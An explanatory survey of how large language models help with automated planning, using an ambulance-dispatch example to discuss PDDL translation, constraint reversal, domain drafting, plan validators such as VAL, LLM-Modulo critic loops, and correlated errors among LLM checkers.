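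The worked example was essential. Without it, GPT-4 wrote a file for a five-block puzzle that looked right but used an invented predicate, `(empty)`, and omitted the fact that the bottom block was on the table. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote a file that the planner could solve. Liu and colleagues then tried 20 problems in each of seven domains. Counting any valid plan, the system solved 97 of the 140 problems with the example and none without it. GPT-4 solved 24 when it had an example and planned by itself. The system's results varied widely by domain. With the example, it solved every problem in two domains and none in Floortile.

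The gap between 97 and 24 tells us little about current models, which plan far better than GPT-4 did.

LLMs were also useful early on for filling in what people leave unsaid. In *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 could turn "Set a table for two" into a complete goal with cups, plates and utensils. But it failed on requests such as "Put the pen into the box that has three books", which required it to count objects in the current situation. A dispatcher's request to "start with the clinic that has more patients" needs the same kind of reasoning.

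Testing only whether a translator's output parses can make the translator look better than it is. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures from Planetarium, an early benchmark for translating descriptions into PDDL. More than 96% of the LLMs' output was syntactically correct, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning, so roughly two thirds or more of the files that parsed described a different problem from the one requested.

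Balyo and colleagues report much better results on an easier task. Their LLMs had to write only the goal, with the domain file and a list of objects in the prompt. The domain could express 45 of the 90 test goals, and for the rest the right answer was to say that it couldn't. Six models from 2025 got between 92% and 96% right, and only one of the 540 answers had invalid syntax. The best and worst models differ by only three or four goals, so the ranking means little. The results also can't show how much LLMs have improved since Planetarium, because the tasks were so different.

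The most worrying errors are false positives, in which the LLM writes a goal for a request that the domain cannot express. Each LLM did this for two to four of the 45 inexpressible requests (4% to 9%). Suppose the dispatcher asks for both patients to reach the hospital before dark, but the domain doesn't represent time. If the LLM drops "before dark" without saying so, the planner will still find a plan, and the dispatcher may believe that it meets the deadline. An earlier prompt produced many more of these errors, and Balyo and colleagues reduced them by adding examples of goals that can't be expressed. A dispatch system's prompt would need such examples too.

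They also left the initial state out of the prompt, because accuracy fell when the problem file was long. That works for a statement like "patient 2 is at the hospital", but an LLM can't tell which clinic has more patients unless it is given the patients' locations. A system for everyday requests would have to include only the relevant facts, and selecting them is another step that can go wrong.

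### A constraint can be valid and backwards

Constraints seem to be harder for LLMs to handle than goals. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2026) added constraints in ordinary English to standard planning benchmarks. It tested four reasoning models with four formal languages on four datasets, and a single added sentence consistently halved performance. This drop doesn't measure translation errors alone, because the tests also included LLMs that planned directly, and the added constraint makes the planning harder too. Still, a good score on plain goals is a poor guide to how a system will handle a constraint such as "patient 1 must arrive first".

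In PDDL3, the correct translation of that sentence is:

```
(sometime-before (at patient2 H) (at patient1 H))
```

The patient who arrives second comes first in the formula. *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark for planning under such constraints, gives the definition. If the first condition ever holds, the second must have held in some earlier state. For a plan that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_n$, we can write this as

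$$\text{for every } i \text{ with } s_i \models \varphi, \text{ there is some } j < i \text{ with } s_j \models \psi$$

where $\varphi$ is the first condition, $\psi$ is the second, and $\models$ means that a condition holds in a state. In the original eight-action plan, patient 1 is at the hospital from $s_4$ onward and patient 2 arrives in $s_8$. With $\varphi$ as "patient 2 is at H", the only state to check is $s_8$, and patient 1 was already there in $s_4$. The plan satisfies the constraint.

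Now suppose an LLM keeps the order of the English sentence and writes:

```
(sometime-before (at patient1 H) (at patient2 H))
```

This parses, and the planner returns a plan of eight actions that uses exactly 4 units of fuel, but the ambulance collects patient 2 first. No validator can detect the mistake, because the plan satisfies every formula in the file. A validator would also reject the plan that the dispatcher wanted, because in that plan patient 1 arrives in $s_4$ and patient 2 was not at the hospital in any earlier state.

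Swapping the two conditions does more harm than leaving the constraint out, because the swapped version forces every valid plan to put the wrong patient first. Without any constraint, the planner might still choose patient 1 first by chance.

Better syntax tools wouldn't help much. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* suggests building type rules into the LLM's text generation, so it can't put an argument of the wrong type into a predicate. This would prevent `(at H patient1)`, which puts a hospital where a patient belongs. But patient 1 and patient 2 have the same type, so both versions of the constraint would pass.

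How often this happens is less clear. *U-Define* (2026) had an LLM translate users' hard constraints into linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of states. Most errors were in the names of conditions, with 13 wrong names and four that included unnecessary words. Four other translations left out a logical operator such as "and". The LLM made no errors in the temporal operators, which express ideas like "always" and "until". This is encouraging, but an LLM can choose the right operator and still put the conditions in the wrong order.

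Such a swap would barely lower the main score in *U-Define*. The score measures how many characters someone would have to change to turn the LLM's formula into the correct one. Translations averaged 83%, while the swapped ambulance constraint would score about 96% because it differs from the correct one in only two of 49 characters. Even rare errors matter when people add many constraints. If an LLM reverses 2% of them, a dispatch center that adds 50 during a flood should expect one reversed constraint.

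### The MIT framework, step by step

*An LLM-powered Collaborative Task Planning Framework* (Favier, La and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed at MIT that gives the user several chances to catch a mistranslated constraint without having to read PDDL. A dispatcher, for example, could type "Get patient 1 in first, and always keep a unit of fuel in reserve."

1. An LLM decomposes the request into simpler constraints. Here these might be "patient 1 is at the hospital before patient 2 is" and "the fuel level never falls below 1". It adds a short explanation of its choices, and the dispatcher can correct it in plain English before it writes anything formal.
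2. An LLM encodes each simple constraint in PDDL3. The second one might become `(always (>= (fuel ambulance1) 1))`.
3. A program checks the syntax, which catches mistakes such as a missing bracket.
4. A different LLM translates the PDDL3 back into English, and the dispatcher compares the result with what they meant.
5. A program called NTCORE+ compiles the constraints into an ordinary numeric planning problem. For the ambulance, it might add a fact that records whether patient 1 has arrived, and rule out patient 2's arrival until that fact is true. A planner called ENHSP then searches for a plan.
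6. PDSim, a visualization program, animates the plan.
7. The dispatcher adds, deletes or switches off constraints and runs the planner again.

In this example, the planner would report that no plan exists, because the four drives use all the fuel. The dispatcher could then switch off the reserve and get a plan. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that a person's constraints can keep the planner away from poor solutions but can also make a problem harder or impossible to solve. They have in mind first responders, who may need a workable plan within minutes when an optimal one would take hours to compute.

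The framework's constraints describe states, so it can't handle a constraint unless the model contains the facts that the constraint refers to. For example, it can't enforce "Stay off the ridge road" with the current ambulance model, which records only whether the vehicle is at H or at C, not which road it took. Somebody would have to add that fact to the domain model or mark the ridge as closed. CaStL, a system by Guo, Kingston and Kavraki (2024), handles such requests more directly. It treats "action blocking" as a separate kind of constraint, alongside goal conditions and the ordering of actions. It translates the constraints into PDDL and Python scripts for a custom solver, so a request to block one kind of drive doesn't depend on any fact about a state.

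The MIT paper is a demonstration and reports no measurements. It doesn't give the share of constraints that the LLM translates correctly, or the number of errors that users catch from the back-translation or the animation. It also doesn't compare how long people take, or how good their plans are, with and without the system. Its claim that the framework speeds up problem-solving is therefore still a hypothesis. As of October 2026, the group does not appear to have published a later evaluation.

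The nearest evidence for the decomposition step comes from NL2Spec, a system cited in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* that lets people clear up ambiguities while an LLM translates their sentences into LTL. Accuracy was 86.11% with this interaction and 44.4% without it. NL2Spec uses a different benchmark from Planetarium, so we can't compare these figures with the PDDL results. But the large gap within NL2Spec's benchmark suggests that a short exchange with the user is worth the time.

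### What back-translation can and can't catch

A faithful back-translation of the swapped constraint would be "patient 2 must reach the hospital before patient 1". The dispatcher can see that this is wrong without knowing PDDL.

But the second LLM may also misread the formula. If it makes the same mistake as the first, it will translate the swapped constraint as "patient 1 must arrive first", which is what the dispatcher asked for. Suppose the first LLM reverses one constraint in 20, and the second independently misreads one in 20. Then one constraint in 400 is wrong but has an explanation that matches the request. If both LLMs always misread the same formulas, the rate is one in 20, and the back-translation catches none of the errors. Favier and colleagues use a different LLM for this step to reduce shared bias, but two models trained on similar text may still share some biases.

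Misreadings can also cause false alarms. If the first LLM writes the correct constraint but the second reverses its meaning when translating it into English, the dispatcher may change the constraint unnecessarily.

For simple constraints, a fixed template is safer than an LLM. LexiCon supports only five types of constraint, including "always", "at most once" and "sometime before". A short program could turn every `sometime-before` formula into "Before [first condition], [second condition] must have happened". The sentences would be clumsy, and long formulas would be hard to read, but the program would never reverse the order of the two conditions. An LLM's more natural wording could appear next to the template's.

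Examples can also show what a constraint means. With 4 units of fuel, there are two eight-action plans, one for each order of the patients. If the system shows the dispatcher which plan the constraint allows and which it rules out, the mistake is obvious without a formula. *A Natural Language Copilot for Interactive Plan Space Exploration*, by Horn and Gnad, presents a tool that could support this. It adds a chat interface to a program for exploring sets of valid plans, so that people without training in planning can inspect alternatives and add constraints. With twelve patients, though, the plans would be much longer and the difference between them easier to miss.

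### Drafting the domain model

Goals and constraints refer to actions and facts that somebody has already defined. An LLM that writes the domain model has to decide what those actions and facts are. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) reviewed about 80 papers and concluded that building a domain is inherently harder than specifying a task within one.

In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues had GPT-4 draft the domain and then let people and tools correct it. Each prompt described the domain and a single action, and included one or two examples from other domains. GPT-4 then wrote that action's preconditions and effects. When it needed a new predicate, it also had to define it in English, and the predicate was added to a list for use in later actions.

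After the last action, the system repeated the process with the full list of predicates. This helped GPT-4 add conditions it had missed. In a household domain, for example, it might not account for closed cupboards until it has written the action for opening one. For the ambulance, GPT-4 might write `drive` without requiring the road to be open, then add that condition in the second round because an action for clearing roads had introduced the predicate `open`.

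In the correction stage, a validator found syntax errors, and GPT-4 used its error messages to repair them. GPT-4 also translated the PDDL model into English so that a person could look for factual errors, such as a missing effect. The person replied in English, and GPT-4 changed the PDDL. Across three domains, the process produced 41 actions with more than 400 literals (a literal is a single fact, or its negation, in a precondition or effect). Guan and colleagues report that GPT-4 could correct all the errors that people and validators pointed out, and that the corrected models solved 48 challenging planning tasks.

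However, the drafts needed a lot of correction. *Planning in the Dark* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2025) reports that the expert in that study needed 59 iterations to fix the errors in a single domain. That is a lot of work for a one-off task, but an ambulance service that plans 20 trips a day would produce about 124 plans per iteration in the first year. Guan and colleagues make a similar argument for correcting the domain model at the start. Otherwise, users have to keep correcting individual plans, and LLMs tend to repeat a mistake in slightly different situations.

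It is hard to tell when a draft is good enough. Tantakoun and colleagues describe a test called *operational equivalence*, which two domain models pass if the same sequences of actions are valid plans in both. If a draft leaves out the limit of one patient, a six-action plan that brings both patients back in one trip is valid in the draft but not in the correct model. The two models therefore aren't equivalent, even though their text differs by only a line or two. However, the test requires a correct model for comparison, and anyone who already has one doesn't need the LLM's draft.

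### Is the expert still necessary?

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn argue that relying on an expert also causes problems, because experts are scarce, projects often have only one, and that person may misunderstand the user. If someone asks for help with shelving books, an expert might write an otherwise correct model that allows any book on any shelf, when the user wanted each category kept together. An expert working for a dispatch service could similarly misunderstand whether "room for one patient" means one stretcher or one person.

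They propose producing many drafts instead of correcting one. Several copies of an LLM each write every action, and a program combines the versions. With $N$ copies and $M$ actions, there are about $N^M$ combinations. The ambulance domain has three actions. If each draft of an action has a 50% chance of being right, a single LLM gets all three right with a probability of $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. With ten copies, the chance that there is at least one correct version of each action is

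$$(1 - 0.5^{10})^3 \approx 99.7\%$$

if the errors are independent. But there are now 1,000 combinations, and on average only 125 of them are correct. The expert's work has become a selection problem.

Huang and colleagues automate the selection in two steps. First, a sentence encoder, a neural network that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, compares each drafted action with its English description, and the program discards drafts that are too dissimilar. Then a symbolic planner generates plans from the remaining combinations, and the program ranks the plans by how closely their actions match the descriptions. Training the encoder partly on subtly wrong actions, such as ones with a condition removed or negated, made it much better at spotting mismatches.

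The method produced solvable combinations in all three test domains when it used ten copies of an open model. In one comparison, filtering reduced 31,483 combinations to 1,051 and raised the share with a plan from 10.9% to 23.0%. Vague descriptions by business students led to 8,039 different solvable models, compared with 3,419 for detailed descriptions. Huang and colleagues see this variety as an advantage because it preserves interpretations that a single expert might have ruled out.

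But a model can have a plan and still be wrong. Leaving out a precondition usually makes a problem easier to solve. An ambulance model that doesn't subtract fuel will always allow a plan that goes over the ridge, while the correct model may not. A solvability test therefore tends to accept models that allow unworkable plans. The encoder is supposed to catch these errors, but it can only compare a draft with the description. If the description doesn't say that the ambulance can carry only one patient, a model without that limit will look like a good match.

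Huang and colleagues claim only that their plans are sound with respect to the drafted actions, and they admit that they had no direct way to measure the quality of the drafts. They asked four planning experts to rank plans without knowing where they came from. Plans based on a reference model had an average rank of 1.79, those from the automatic method 2.97, and those that an LLM wrote directly 3.62. The reference plan came first in 14 of the 24 rankings. The automatic method beat the LLMs of the time, but a trusted model still gave clearly better plans.

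An LLM can also review the formal problem. MIT News describes LLMFP, a system in which an LLM formulates a problem for a solver, examines the solution, and repairs the formulation if something looks wrong. It can add constraints that people take for granted, such as that a coffee shop can't ship a negative amount. This is most likely to work when the mistake leads to an absurd result. Bringing in patient 2 first is a sensible plan, so it wouldn't prompt the LLM to look for an error.

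*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) has an LLM reviewer compare a problem file with the original description and list what needs repair. The reviewer is told not to switch between asking for a fact and asking for its removal, which suggests that reviewers without this rule did so. It is also told to prefer the interpretation that makes the problem executable, unless the description clearly rules that out. This is reasonable for filling in details that a user forgot to mention, but it could be dangerous in a flood. If a report says that a bridge is "affected", the reviewer might assume that the bridge is open because that makes a plan possible.

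An expert is therefore least necessary for translating goals. The 2025 models already translated most of them correctly, the dispatcher can check a short back-translation, and a mistake affects only one plan. Constraints need the same check, with more attention to order. Balyo and colleagues still have an expert write the domain model once and update it only when the game changes, while the LLM translates hundreds of test goals. An ambulance service could do the same. The expert would still need to ask the dispatchers what "room for one patient" means, and checking where several LLM drafts differ would be a good way to notice that the phrase is ambiguous.

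## Who should check the finished plan?

Once a domain model exists, a validator can check any plan against it, whoever wrote the plan. Suppose an LLM overlooks the limit of one patient and proposes to fetch both patients in a single trip. In the domain description, `load` might look like this:

```
(:action load
  :parameters   (?a - ambulance ?p - patient ?x - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?a ?x) (at ?p ?x) (empty ?a))
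  :effect       (and (in ?p ?a)
                     (not (at ?p ?x))
                     (not (empty ?a))))
```

A validator steps through the proposal until an action fails:

| Step | Proposed action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive from H to C by the bridge | Possible, 3 units of fuel left |
| 2 | Load patient 1 | Possible, ambulance no longer empty |
| 3 | Load patient 2 | Impossible, because `(empty ambulance1)` is false |

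VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) also gives advice on repairing a faulty plan. Here it would identify the third action and the precondition that has to become true.

This advice shows the step where a plan fails, which can be long after the decision that caused the failure. If the ambulance drives out over the ridge and makes its other trips over the bridge, the plan fails at step 7 for lack of fuel, although the mistake was in step 1.

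According to its web page, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, VAL can also handle actions that take time and quantities that change during an action, such as the fuel in a tank during a long drive. It works equally well on plans that people write. In *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, Howey, Long and Fox describe using VAL in a tool for building plans jointly with a person.

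VAL may itself have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) point out that its C++ code contains many speed optimizations, which make it hard to see whether the code matches the intended meaning of PDDL. INVAL, an alternative, follows the definitions more closely but is much slower. Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote the definitions in Isabelle/HOL, a system for machine-checked proofs, where the definition of a valid plan is less than a quarter the size of VAL's. For an eight-action ambulance plan, a wrong entry in the domain model is much more likely than a bug in VAL.

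### LLM-Modulo

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete division of roles built around external checks. An LLM guesses a plan, a set of critics tests it, and a controller sends their criticism back to the LLM for another try.

*Hard critics* test correctness, including timing and the use of resources. VAL can do this for PDDL problems. *Soft critics* judge things like style and the user's preferences, and may themselves be LLMs. If a critic needs the plan in a particular format, an LLM converts it. The loop ends when all the hard critics, and possibly the soft ones, accept the plan, or after a set number of rounds.

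In the ambulance example, the LLM might first propose the single trip, which VAL rejects at step 3. The controller adds VAL's report to the prompt. The second proposal makes two trips but takes the ridge once, and VAL rejects it at step 7. The third is the eight-action plan, which VAL accepts. A soft critic might then suggest telling patient 2 how long the wait will be.

A critic can return only "wrong, try again", point out one error, list all the errors, or suggest a repair. The controller can pass on one criticism at a time or have an LLM summarize them. If the LLM keeps proposing similar plans, the controller can prompt it for a different one.

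The system is sound if its hard critics are sound, because it returns only plans they approve. It finds a plan only if the LLM proposes a valid one before the rounds run out.

In this framework, an expert works with an LLM once per domain to produce the domain model that the critics use, and the user completes the specification for each problem with an LLM's help. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop of proposing and criticizing plans, partly because repeated prompting takes too much of people's time.

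Their other reason is the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unconscious cues. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argues that a person who knows the right answer can steer an LLM towards it without meaning to. If a dispatcher keeps asking "are you sure about the fuel?" until the plan works, the dispatcher has done the checking. Such prompting is of little use to a dispatcher who can't tell whether the plan is right.

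Unlike LLM-Modulo, TRIPS had users revise the plan turn by turn, because they couldn't state their goals fully in advance. LLM-Modulo works best when users can specify everything they want at the start. If a dispatcher remembers only after seeing the accepted plan that patient 1 has to arrive first, they must change the specification and start the loop again.

Symbolic planners already return valid plans, and Kambhampati and colleagues concede that they can be orders of magnitude more efficient than LLM-Modulo on problems they can solve. They still argue for LLM-Modulo's loop because critics are easier to combine than planners, so the system can handle requirements that no single planner's language can express. They compare it to NASA mission planning, where people and programs each certify that they found no problem with a plan. The original ambulance problem doesn't need this loop, but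 a flood plan that must also satisfy a hospital's staffing rules and a police road plan might.

### What the loop gained in 2024

Kambhampati and colleagues report that with the plan validator VAL as the critic, the LLM's score in Blocksworld rose to 82% within 15 rounds. In Logistics, a package delivery domain, it rose to 70%. In disguised Blocksworld it reached only about 10%, because the LLM rarely proposed a plausible plan for VAL to accept.

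*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) tested the loop on 180 travel requests, such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for $1,400. The critics in the loop checked the budget, the room type and similar requirements. Within ten rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's rose from 0% to 5%. With critics, the older GPT-3.5-Turbo planned nine trips successfully, one more than the newer GPT-4-Turbo did without them.

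Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, repeated the travel test with newer models and added three scheduling tasks, again with a limit of ten rounds:

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in the loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel requests | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
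| Meetings with friends | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The loop helped in every case, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o's jump on the city trips started from an oddly low score, below the 6.2% that the smaller GPT-4o-mini solved without the loop.

The critics can guarantee only what they test, although Gundawar and colleagues describe every plan that leaves the loop as guaranteed correct. In the meeting task, the goal was to see as many friends as possible, but the only critic apart from the format check tested whether each meeting was feasible, so a feasible plan to meet one friend out of ten would pass.

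The gains may not come from the criticism itself, because the LLM also gets more attempts and a reliable checker picks out any that succeed. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, separated the two effects by repeatedly sending GPT-4 the same prompt, without criticism, until a sound checker accepted an answer. They tested 100 problems in each of four domains. In graph coloring, which requires coloring the points of a network so that no two connected points match, GPT-4 solved 16% in one attempt, 40% in 15 attempts without criticism, and 34% to 38% with criticism. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker.

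Their Blocksworld results fit that conclusion less well. GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems when the checker reported only that the plan was wrong, and 87% when it reported the first error. Listing every error gave 83%, and 15 attempts without criticism gave 68%. For plans like the ambulance's, it therefore seems worth reporting which precondition failed, but one at a time is enough. Gundawar and colleagues found a similar pattern in calendar scheduling, where reporting the first error worked about as well as listing them all, and both worked better than only rejecting the plan.

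More attempts also help less than they would if each had an independent chance of success. GPT-4 solved 40% of the Blocksworld problems in one attempt and 68% within 15. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 40% chance, 15 attempts would solve more than 99.9%. Some problems were too hard for the model, and trying again rarely helped with those.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Corrêa and colleagues later compared frontier LLMs with competition planners, but they gave each model only one attempt, so their results don't show what the loop would add now. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, so it could still improve, but naming a broken precondition wouldn't help on a task where the model ran out of reasoning tokens.

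VAL can also be useful during training. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses it to reward the LLM for producing valid plans, not just text that resembles a reference plan. An LLM trained this way might need fewer rounds, but its plans would still need checking because the reward doesn't guarantee that every plan is valid.

### Can an LLM check its own plan?

If an LLM could check plans reliably, nobody would need a formal model to get the benefits of the loop. The hope that it can rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Kambhampati objects that this is a fact about algorithms, and that there is no reason to expect an LLM to be better at checking answers than at finding them if it does both by approximate recall.

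Stechly and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 as both planner and critic, for up to 15 rounds. One of their domains was Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The last column of this table shows the results when a sound checker named the first error instead:

| Domain | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Sound checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% |
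| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% |

In three of the four domains, GPT-4 would have done better to stop after its first answer, because it often rejected correct answers when checking them. In a separate test of its verdicts, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings, so a correct first answer rarely survived. Its overall accuracy in that test was 72.4%, lower than the 76.4% that a checker would have scored by rejecting everything. In Game of 24, GPT-4 in some cases calculated correctly that an expression equals 24 and then marked it wrong.

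Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind got much better results in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. Their prompt described VAL's procedure in ordinary language, telling the LLM to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, test them and write out the resulting state. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate from 49.8% to 89.3%, using a majority vote of five critiques in each round. Using VAL as the critic gave only a slightly higher rate, 91.5%.

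Most of the gain from self-critique depended on giving the model the domain definition and instructions for checking each action. On a larger set with three to seven blocks, self-critique with the full prompt raised the score from about 56% to 79.5%. When Bohnet and colleagues removed both elements and just asked the model to think through the plan and verify it, the score rose only from 56.1% to 57.5%. The poor results of 2024 therefore partly reflect how researchers asked for the critique.

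But the gain from self-critique also depends on the model. GPT-4o rose only from 42.8% to 64.2%, and the small open model Gemma 2 27B didn't improve in Blocksworld at all. In the DeepMind study, models most often erred by accepting bad plans and very rarely rejected good ones. Checking with VAL also gave clearly better results on some harder sets. On problems with three to seven blocks, Gemini reached 92.7% with VAL and 79.5% with self-critique.

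Reasoning models seem to be far better at checking plans than non-reasoning LLMs. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi et al., 2025) tested whether two LLMs could tell if plans from a simplified version of PlanBench were valid. GPT-4o was right 80.37% of the time and wrongly rejected about a third of the valid plans. GPT-5, at low reasoning effort, was right 99.59% of the time. PlanBench problems are small, so this doesn't tell us how well GPT-5 would check a plan with 1,000 steps. GPT-5 might also be worse at checking its own plans, since the misunderstanding that led to an error could keep it from noticing the error.

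Ramani and colleagues set out to show the value of formal checking. In their main method, the LLM translated each plan and its goal into a formal model, and the program NuSMV tested whether the plan reached the goal. This worked less well than asking GPT-5 directly. NuSMV couldn't process 6.87% of the translations and was correct on 95.89% of the rest, so it gave the right answer for about 89% of all the plans. NuSMV checks models rigorously, but an LLM had written these from scratch for each plan. A validator has a much better model to work from when an expert has already reviewed the domain model and the service uses it every day.

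### How many bad plans get through

A checker that is right most of the time can still pass a lot of bad plans. Suppose an LLM proposes 100 plans, of which 30 are valid, and the checker passes 95% of valid plans and 20% of invalid ones. It passes 28.5 valid plans and 14 invalid ones on average, so only 67% of the accepted plans are valid. In general, if $p$ is the share of proposals that are valid, and the checker passes a share $t$ of the valid ones and $f$ of the invalid ones, then

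$$P(\text{valid} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1 - p)\,f}$$

GPT-4's results in the Blocksworld test by Stechly and colleagues were very close to this example. It accepted 131 of 155 valid plans and 64 of 345 invalid ones, so 67% of the 195 plans it accepted were valid.

A better planner improves the result even if the checker stays the same. If 68% of proposals are valid, which is Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate on the frontier tasks, 91% of the plans that the checker in the example accepts would be valid. A better checker helps more. The figures that Ramani and colleagues report for GPT-5 imply that it accepted about 0.5% of invalid plans. At that rate, about 99% of the plans it accepted would be valid even if only 30% of proposals were.

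Repeated rounds make false approvals more likely. Suppose the bridge is closed and the problem has no solution, but the LLM keeps proposing plans until the checker accepts one. Any plan it accepts is a mistake. A checker that passes 20% of invalid plans has an 89% chance of accepting at least one within ten rounds, if its errors are independent. If it passes only 0.5%, the chance is about 5%. Bohnet and colleagues saw wrongly accepted plans accumulate in this way over ten rounds.

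When a checker wrongly rejects a valid plan, it usually only adds another round, unless it does so as often as GPT-4 did in graph coloring. So a dispatcher choosing between two LLM checkers should care more about how many invalid plans each one accepts than about overall accuracy. Running VAL on the plans the LLM accepts catches the errors that the domain model covers.

### What each kind of checker can detect

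Some errors lie outside the domain model. A simulator, which imitates how the situation would develop if someone carried out the plan, can catch some of these, and so can an LLM. Here is how the three might deal with five problems in a flood plan:

| Problem | Validator | Simulator | LLM critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ambulance loads two patients | Detects it if the model has the limit | Detects it if the simulation has the limit | Often detects it |
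| The model lists a flooded bridge as open | Misses it | Detects it if it has current water levels | May detect it if it has the road reports |
| The plan meets its deadline only if there is no traffic | Misses it if drive times are fixed | Detects it over many runs with varying traffic | May raise it as a concern |
| "Patient 1 first" is the wrong way round in the formal problem | Misses it | Misses it, though its display may help a person notice | May detect it if it has the original request |
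| Nobody has told patient 2 about the wait | Misses it | Misses it | May detect it |

A validator is the most dependable checker, but it covers the least. A simulator can include things that are awkward to write in PDDL, such as how quickly water rises, but it has to model them correctly, and Kambhampati and colleagues point out that somebody has to write the simulator too. A successful run shows only that the plan worked under that run's conditions, so a simulator with random traffic needs many runs. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, simulators did the checking in several studies that credited LLMs with planning or self-correction.

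LLM critics can check for the widest range of problems, and they can read the same messages and road reports as the dispatcher. But they can also miss an obvious error or invent one. In the planning tests by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4's critiques often made false claims about whether an action's preconditions held. Such errors matter less in a soft critic, because a mistaken remark about the clinic's waiting room can't make an invalid plan valid. It can still waste a round or lead the LLM to change a good plan.

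An LLM can write the critic as a program, which draws on its broad knowledge without relying on its judgment each time. Gundawar and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo a description of each travel critic, the format of the plans and the available data. The code needed only minor repairs, such as corrected function calls, to work as well as the existing critics. The program applies the same rule to every plan, and an ambulance service can test it once on plans with known faults. An error in the code will also repeat, so the test should include unusual cases.

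### When two checkers make the same mistake

A second checker is most useful when it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. In the back-translation example, both LLMs were wrong once in 400 cases with independent errors, and once in 20 if they always failed together. For two checkers with the same error rate $e$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \rho\,e(1 - e)$$

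Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for LLMs that judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, had accuracies of 91% to 93%, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If the errors of two LLMs that check constraints were equally correlated, both would be wrong about once in 34 cases, much closer to one in 20 than to one in 400. The true figure could be quite different, because the right answer is more clear-cut when checking plans than when judging responses.

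Using models from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. The earlier *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more shared errors among models with the same developer or architecture, but also among accurate models in general. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Better LLMs will make fewer mistakes, but a second LLM may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

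It isn't clear why different checkers make the same mistakes. Models may learn the same misconceptions from similar training data, but some requests are easy for anyone to misread. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLMs and a different type of automated judge, and lists literal reading and unstated conventions among the possible reasons. If a dispatcher writes "get them both in on the next run", several checkers could reasonably take that to mean a single trip.

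Adding weaker models brings in different errors, but also more of them. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, adding five small open models to six frontier judges raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three models from different companies scored 93.3% without them. Asking one model several times can also help, since it averages out random errors. In the DeepMind study, five votes raised the Blocksworld score from 85.5% to 89.3%, though repeated voting can't correct an error the model makes every time.

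VAL isn't trained on data, so it doesn't have an LLM's learned biases. But it reads the same files as the symbolic planner, so it can't catch an error in them, like the flooded bridge. Somebody has to catch those errors by comparing the files with a separate source, such as a sensor or a call to the crew.

An LLM can create the same problem if it both drafts the domain model and proposes the plans. If it leaves out the limit of one patient both times, it will propose the single trip, and VAL will accept it.

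## What can people add that the formal model lacks?

In the flooded bridge example, VAL accepts the eight-action plan because the problem file still lists `(open bridge)`, but a volunteer on the riverbank can see that the ambulance won't get across.

Once somebody deletes that entry, a complete planner reports that no plan brings in both patients, but it can still find a plan for either patient alone. The ambulance uses all 4 units of fuel on a round trip over the ridge. If the goal is patient 1 alone, the planner finds a plan with four actions: drive out over the ridge, load, drive back and unload. The same plan works for patient 2.

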